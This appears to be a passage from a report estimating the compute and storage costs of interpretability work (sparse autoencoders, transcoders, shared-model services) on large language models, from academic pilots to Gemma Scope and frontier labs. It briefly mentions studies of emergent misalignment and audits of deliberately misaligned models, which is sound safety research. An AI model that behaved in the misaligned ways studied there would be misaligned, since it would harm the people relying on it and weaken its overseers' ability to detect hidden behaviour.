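Academic research on the internals of models above 100 billion parameters has so far relied on borrowed machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank many early testers of a pilot programme for Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF runs mainly on DeltaAI, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and has a National Science Foundation award. In Germany, Heithoff and colleagues ran Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's MoE model with about 400 billion parameters, on the FAU server, which the university lent without a formal agreement. Both papers describe infrastructure and report no new findings about how these two models work internally.

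A university is more likely to have a single H200 with plenty of CPU memory than a server with eight H200s. CPU offloading could let a group do some of this work on that single GPU in large batches.

### What happened in the European pilot

Heithoff and colleagues tested whether a small university could run its own version of NDIF. Their service, eDIF, ran on the Ansbach server from 12 May to 25 June 2025. They received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers from seven European countries.

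The server hosted GPT-2 on one of its eight GPUs, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on two and a 70-billion-parameter one on the other five. Two models couldn't share a GPU, so much of the memory was unused. In a 16-bit format, the three models' weights would take up about 158 GB of the 384 GB available. GPT-2 needs only 0.25 GB for its weights but occupied a 48 GB card.

The most popular uses included activation patching and the logit lens, which converts intermediate-layer activations into next-token predictions. Requests rose from a handful a day to more than 700 on the busiest day. The server handled most of them, but it sometimes froze, and models split over several GPUs occasionally crashed.

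Users rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for getting started and ease of use. Half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person reported more than 50%. These data are weak because, as Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge, few participants gave feedback. The fractions suggest only six answers. The respondents had also volunteered for the pilot because they needed the hardware.

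eDIF's users complained that downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes. They wanted automatic retries after a lost connection, compressed downloads, and a way to switch models within a session. They also asked for larger models and for small recent ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3. Some had planned to train SAEs, but eDIF had no built-in way to do this on the server.

The Ansbach server stayed open to selected users after the pilot, and the team was negotiating with Heilbronn University for access to H200s.

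### Which experiments suit a shared model

A shared service removes the need to buy GPUs, load the weights and make the code work on a split model. It works best for experiments that run for a few minutes and return little data. Anything that moves large numbers of activations off the server soon becomes impractical, as these download times at 60 MB per second show:

| Activations | Size | Download time |
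|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, last token at every layer, 5,000 prompts | 21 GB | 6 minutes |
| Kimi, one layer, 320 million tokens | 4.6 TB | 21 hours |
| Kimi, one layer, 3 billion tokens | 43 TB | 8 days |
| Kimi, input and output of every MLP, 5 billion tokens | 8.7 PB | 4.6 years |

A faster connection would speed up the downloads but not the computation. Collecting activations from Kimi for 3 billion tokens would occupy one server for about 60 hours at Goodfire's speed. On a service that runs one request at a time, all other users would have to wait. Training the dictionary on the server would avoid the download, but it would take the same 60 hours and also need memory for the dictionary.

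A shared model can suit short gradient experiments, such as attribution patching on 1,000 short prompts. Computing full attribution graphs for long prompts, or patching every attention head over a whole dataset, would delay other users' jobs. A group needs its own server for work that long, at least temporarily.

Researchers can also reduce the amount of data an experiment downloads by saving only what they need. The attribution patching example in the NNsight paper saves activations and gradients at every token position, downloads them and then keeps only the positions it needs. For a 100-token prompt on Llama 3.1 405B, with one site per layer, the download is 826 MB. Selecting a single position before saving reduces it to about 8 MB. Computing the attribution scores on the server would reduce it further, to a few numbers per layer.

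The probe study on Llama 3.1 405B could therefore run almost entirely on NDIF at no charge, as long as the model is available and the queue is short. The researcher can divide the prompts into small requests. The steering tests would take much more server time, so the researcher could reasonably try a few strengths on the shared model and rent a server for the full set.

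## What frontier labs have spent on published interpretability work

Frontier labs don't have to queue for a shared model or apply for GPU time, and they have trained much larger dictionaries than most academic groups could, but they disclose far less about the compute they used. Of the large dictionary projects in the table below, only Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope gives a figure for total compute. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep the sizes of their models secret, so outsiders can't calculate the missing figures from the compute formulas.

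The table includes one project from outside the frontier labs. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two SAEs for the full-size DeepSeek R1.

| Project | Target model | Target's size | Dictionaries | Tokens | Storage | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 | public, 2–27 billion | over 400 SAEs, up to 1 million latents each | 4–16 billion each | about 20 PiB | about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training |
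| Google, Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 | public, 0.27–27 billion | several types, over 1 trillion parameters in total | not given | about 110 PB | not given |
| OpenAI (2024) | GPT-4 | withheld | largest SAE has 16 million latents | 40 billion | not given | no total given |
| Anthropic (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | withheld | SAEs with 1, 4 and 34 million latents | not given | not given | not given |
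| Anthropic (2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | withheld | CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million latents | about 16 billion for the largest | not given | not given |
| Goodfire (2025) | DeepSeek R1 | public, 671 billion | two SAEs, size not given | not given | not given | not given |

Templeton and colleagues omit Claude 3 Sonnet's size because the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". Goodfire studied R1, which is public, so anyone can estimate the compute needed to train an SAE for it. R1 has the same width as Kimi K2 Thinking, so an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on 3 billion tokens would take about 19 H100-hours for either model.

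### Checking Google's total for Gemma Scope

In Google's announcement of Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues put the project's compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. In the technical paper, they put it at over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

The two figures agree. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion. The 6-FLOP rule gives

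$$0.20 \times 6 \times (175\times10^{9}) \times (300\times10^{9}) = 6.3\times10^{22},$$

$$0.15 \times 6 \times (9\times10^{9}) \times (8\times10^{12}) = 6.5\times10^{22}.$$

The 15% figure leaves out some of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The model learned from the predictions of a larger model, and Google didn't count the compute for producing those predictions. If the larger model had 27 billion parameters, running it on the same text would take as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter one, and the share would fall to about 7.5%.

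The list of released SAEs gives an independent check on the total. Google trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the 2B and 9B models. Each site has SAEs of two widths, and a few layers have wider ones with up to a million latents. That makes about 430 combinations of model, layer, site and width. Summing $12dmT$ over one SAE per combination gives $1.2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, less than a fifth of the total.

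Most of the rest comes from Google training several versions of each SAE with different numbers of active latents. It released over 2,000 SAEs altogether, or between four and five per combination. Counting all of them raises the estimate to $5.6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, 14% below Google's figure. Trial runs could account for the difference. Running the Gemma models adds little, since one pass of the 9B model over 8 billion tokens takes $1.4\times10^{20}$ FLOPs.

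Running $6.5\times10^{22}$ FLOPs at half of an H100's peak speed would take about 36,500 H100-hours, slightly less than the minimum for a CLT on Kimi K2 Thinking. Google used its own TPUs, but renting H100s for this at late-2026 prices would cost $164,000 to $295,000. Storing 20 PiB for a month would cost another $310,000 at Nebius or $1.35 million in CoreWeave's fastest tier.

Google's preference for storing activations over regenerating them therefore doesn't apply to a group that rents all its compute and storage. At Nebius's prices, storing the activations from one site of Gemma 2 9B for a month costs about $1,500, while regenerating them takes about 100 H100-hours, or $450.

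### Why Gemma Scope 2 took 110 PB

McDougall and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, Gemma Scope 2 is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. It took almost five times as much storage as the original Gemma Scope, although its largest target model still had only 27 billion parameters.

The amount of data grew mainly because Google covered every layer of all five Gemma 3 models. The data per token depends on the number of layers multiplied by the width, summed over the models. This sum is about 646,000 for the five Gemma 3 models and 210,000 for the two models that the first Gemma Scope suite covered fully. Gemma Scope 2 also has transcoders at every layer, which need the MLP's input as well as the three vectors from the SAE sites. Using four vectors per layer instead of three brings the increase to a factor of 4.1, which explains most of the growth.

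If Google again stored 32-bit values, one token would take up 10.3 MB across the five models, and the 110 PB would hold activations for about 10.6 billion tokens. That is plausible, since most SAEs in the first suite were trained on 8 billion tokens. Gemma 3 27B accounts for about half of the storage.

The number of latents and the sparsity level affect compute but not storage. McDougall and colleagues list these variants for each model:

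- At every layer, SAEs for three sites, with two widths and two sparsity levels.
- At every layer, transcoders with the same widths and sparsity levels, both with and without a linear connection from input to output.
- At four selected layers, more widths and sparsity levels, with up to a million latents for the residual stream.
- Crosscoders over those four layers, and CLTs for the two smallest models.

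The first two items alone come to 1,240 dictionaries for the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. Each dictionary also has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version of the model. To train the counterparts, Google first had to generate the chat models' replies to public collections of user prompts.

The announced total of over 1 trillion parameters probably counts only one version of each dictionary. The all-layer SAEs have 1.1 trillion parameters at one sparsity level each. The all-layer dictionaries for the original models have about 3.6 trillion, including both sparsity levels and both kinds of transcoder.

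Google hasn't given a compute total. Based on the design, training 3.6 trillion parameters on 8 billion tokens each would take roughly $1.7\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, or about 97,000 H100-hours. That is 2.7 times as much as the first suite and about 8% of the compute for training Gemma 3 27B on its 14 trillion tokens. The real total could be higher because this estimate leaves out the multi-layer dictionaries, the wider SAEs and the chat versions, or lower if Google used sparse kernels for the single-layer dictionaries.

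### Single dictionaries on closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic studied larger or more capable models than Google, but covered less of each. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAE on the residual stream at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. Storing activations for its 40 billion training tokens from one layer of a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B would take 1.3 PB in 16-bit precision, about 1% of what Google stored for Gemma Scope 2.

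Dense training of the same SAE on Llama 3.1 405B would take $1.3\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, twice as much as the whole first Gemma Scope suite. The sparse kernels that Gao and colleagues used could reduce this to about $2\times10^{22}$. Llama stands in for GPT-4, whose width OpenAI has not published.

In one chart, Gao and colleagues plot the error of a series of SAEs against their compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining (its main training run on text). The axis labels run from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth, but they don't identify the 16-million-latent SAE on the chart.

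When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 10% figure measures how much the reconstructions degraded the model, not how much compute it took to train the SAE.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" acknowledges that the 64-token texts it used with GPT-4 may be too short for the model's most interesting behaviours to appear, a problem that a larger dictionary wouldn't fix.

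In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. They used the SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more generally. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size.

Anthropic also began with a single layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because its vectors are smaller than those inside the MLP, so training takes less compute. The SAE learned latents that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although it was trained only on text.

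The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku was a much bigger job because it covers all the layers. Ameisen and colleagues give compute estimates only for Gemma 2, but these can be scaled up. A CLT with 30 million latents trained on 16 billion tokens has 6 times as many latents and 5.3 times as many tokens as their Gemma 2 9B example. It would take about 123,000 H100-hours on a model of that shape, and about 365,000 H100-hours on one with the depth and width of Kimi K2 Thinking.

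These estimates are illustrative, since Haiku could be smaller or larger than either model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls Haiku Anthropic's "lightweight production model". Even at the dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would have 2.4 trillion parameters. At late-2026 prices, the lower estimate comes to $550,000 to $990,000, excluding the extra cost of failed runs or slow code.

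### What changed in 2026

Some of Anthropic's newer methods use resources differently from dictionaries. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a way to translate activations into ordinary text by training two language models together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

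Training a natural language autoencoder requires running two language models on every example, though it doesn't require millions of latents. If each model has as many active parameters as the target, $N$, writing a description takes $2N$ FLOPs per token, and training each model on it takes another $6N$ per token. A 100-token description of one activation therefore takes about $1{,}400N$ FLOPs. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is roughly 22,000 times the compute needed to train an SAE with 131,072 latents on one activation.

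The full cost also depends on how many activations the training needs, which could be far fewer than the billions used for SAEs. Using a smaller pair of language models would also reduce the cost. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents equipped with this method did better than the baselines on an auditing benchmark, where the task was to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic released the training code and trained versions for popular open models, so other groups can measure the cost.

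Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the paper reports that Claude can describe and reason with a small set of its representations, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The summary includes no compute figure, and the finding alone isn't enough to estimate one.

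SAE research at Anthropic has continued on a smaller scale. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present SAEs trained on activations averaged over whole conversation turns. Replacing the vectors for a 200-token turn with one average makes the cache for that turn 200 times smaller. The language model must still process all the text, so collecting the activations takes as much GPU time as before. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

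### How far ahead the labs are

Frontier labs have no clear lead in the size of the models they study. The largest models studied whose size is known are DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and Goodfire trained SAEs for both. GPT-4 and the Claude models could be larger, but nobody outside the labs can confirm this. Templeton and colleagues call Claude 3 Sonnet medium-sized, and Haiku is in Anthropic's lightest range.

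Studying a large model can reveal behaviour that small ones may not have. Goodfire found that steering R1 failed from the first token of its reasoning and worked only after the model had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire had not seen this in models without reasoning training. A group can test such effects with a single SAE rather than one for every layer.

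The labs have trained clearly larger individual dictionaries. The largest SAEs for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet have 16 million and 34 million latents, compared with 262,144 for the transcoders in the academic-scale study by Shabalin and Piotrowski. The Sonnet SAE still has around 12 million latents when dead ones are excluded.

Google's work has the broadest coverage, but only on models of up to 27 billion parameters. None of the projects in the table covers every layer of a larger model of known size. Training an SAE with 131,072 latents at each of the 378 sites in Llama 3.1 405B, on 3 billion tokens per site, would take about 16,000 H100-hours, less than half of Gemma Scope's total. But the activations would fill 37 PB even in 16-bit precision, so storage and data handling are probably larger obstacles than compute.

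The largest documented storage totals come from small models because Google recorded activations at hundreds of sites, while OpenAI and Goodfire recorded one layer at a time. The size of a cache is therefore a better indication of how many layers a project covered than of how advanced the model studied was.

The gap in total spending is large, but a well-funded research programme could close it. Gemma Scope used 36,500 H100-hours, about 33 times the compute for Shabalin and Piotrowski's paper, and the low estimate for the Haiku CLT is about 110 times the paper's compute. Published dictionary work has still been a minor expense compared with frontier training. Gemma Scope took less than 0.2% of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

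These comparisons probably understate what the labs spend on interpretability. Published totals often leave out abandoned runs, and the labs don't have to publish internal work. Salaries and engineering time are also missing.

The spending gap also matters less for groups that can use the results. Google released the weights of both Gemma Scope suites, so a university can study every layer of Gemma 3 27B without paying to train the dictionaries. Goodfire published databases of the text that most strongly activates each R1 latent, because few independent researchers can run the model. Outside researchers have no such shortcut for the dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet or Haiku, because they can't obtain the models' activations.

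### Dictionary training as a share of pretraining

Google's 15% figure is the compute for several models' dictionaries as a share of the training compute for only one of those models. The table below separates the dictionaries by model and adds two of the larger dictionaries from the earlier estimates. It uses the estimates above and assumes the same number of sparsity versions for each SAE.

| Target | Dictionaries | Estimated FLOPs | Share of target's pretraining |
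|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SAEs at every layer | $1.3\times10^{22}$ | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAEs at every layer | $4.1\times10^{22}$ | about 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | SAEs at three layers | $8\times10^{20}$ | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | one SAE, 16.8 million latents | $1.3\times10^{23}$ | 0.35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | CLT, 10 million latents | $3.1\times10^{23}$ | 0.8% |

The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B took almost half as much compute as the model. The model trained on only 2 trillion tokens, and half the dictionary compute went to SAEs with a million latents at three layers. The shares for Llama are much smaller, but its dictionaries also cover less of the model or have few latents per layer.

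A general formula makes the comparison easier. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE with $m$ latents at each of three sites in every layer. Each trains on $T$ tokens, and the language model trained on $D$ tokens. A standard dense transformer has about $12Ld^2$ parameters, so the share is

$$\frac{3L \times 12dmT}{6 \times 12Ld^2 \times D} = \frac{m}{2d}\times\frac{T}{D} .$$

The ratio of SAE training compute to pretraining compute depends on the number of latents relative to the model's width and the number of SAE training tokens relative to pretraining tokens. The number of layers cancels out, because a deeper model needs more SAEs but also took more compute to train.

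### Whether full coverage would cost more than the model

Templeton and colleagues considered even their 34-million-latent SAE incomplete. They expected that finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, across all layers, would take far more compute than training the model. One reason they gave is that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, and a model may know about many things that appear only a few times in a billion tokens.

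The share of pretraining compute needed for full SAE coverage depends on how the number of latents grows with model size. For Gemma 2 9B, training one SAE with 131,072 latents at every site would take 1.8% of pretraining compute, assuming one SAE training token for every thousand pretraining tokens. Llama 3.1 405B is 4.6 times as wide and has 45 times as many parameters. If the number of latents needed grows with width, Llama needs about 600,000 per site and the share stays at 1.8%. If it grows with the parameter count, Llama needs 5.9 million per site and the share rises to 18%.

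Nobody has measured which of these is more accurate. Larger GPT-4-family models need more latents, so the dictionary size can't stay fixed, but this doesn't show how quickly it has to grow. The number of training tokens also rises with the number of latents, so both fractions in the formula can increase.

Templeton and colleagues' expectation looks reasonable at the largest published dictionary sizes. Training an SAE with 16.8 million latents on 40 billion tokens at each of Llama's 378 sites would take 131% of the model's pretraining compute. If the number of tokens had to grow in proportion to the number of latents, each SAE would need 384 billion tokens, and the total would be more than 12 times the pretraining compute.

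Extra compute also brings slow improvement. For the best SAE at a given budget, Gao and colleagues fitted the error on one layer of GPT-4 as

$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the SAE's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining. A hundred times more compute lowers the second term by about a third. Going from a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to the full amount would reduce the error from 0.24 to 0.15, all for one layer. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, so it could be well off, but the curve gives little hope that brute force would produce a complete dictionary.

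Sparse kernels reduce SAE training compute by up to a factor of 6, which could lower the 131% estimate to about 22%. Gao and colleagues also suggest combining SAEs with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router would choose a small group of latents for each activation so that the encoder wouldn't have to score all of them. They expect this to make much larger dictionaries practical to train, but they didn't build an SAE with this design.

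Researchers may not need a dictionary that covers every concept in the model. Templeton and colleagues had too many latents to inspect one by one, so they used targeted prompts to find relevant ones, keeping those that were active on several examples of a concept and inactive on contrasting examples. This kind of search only requires the dictionary to contain the concepts in question. Full coverage matters more for a claim that a model has no hidden mechanism of some kind, because a missing latent could be the one that would reveal it.
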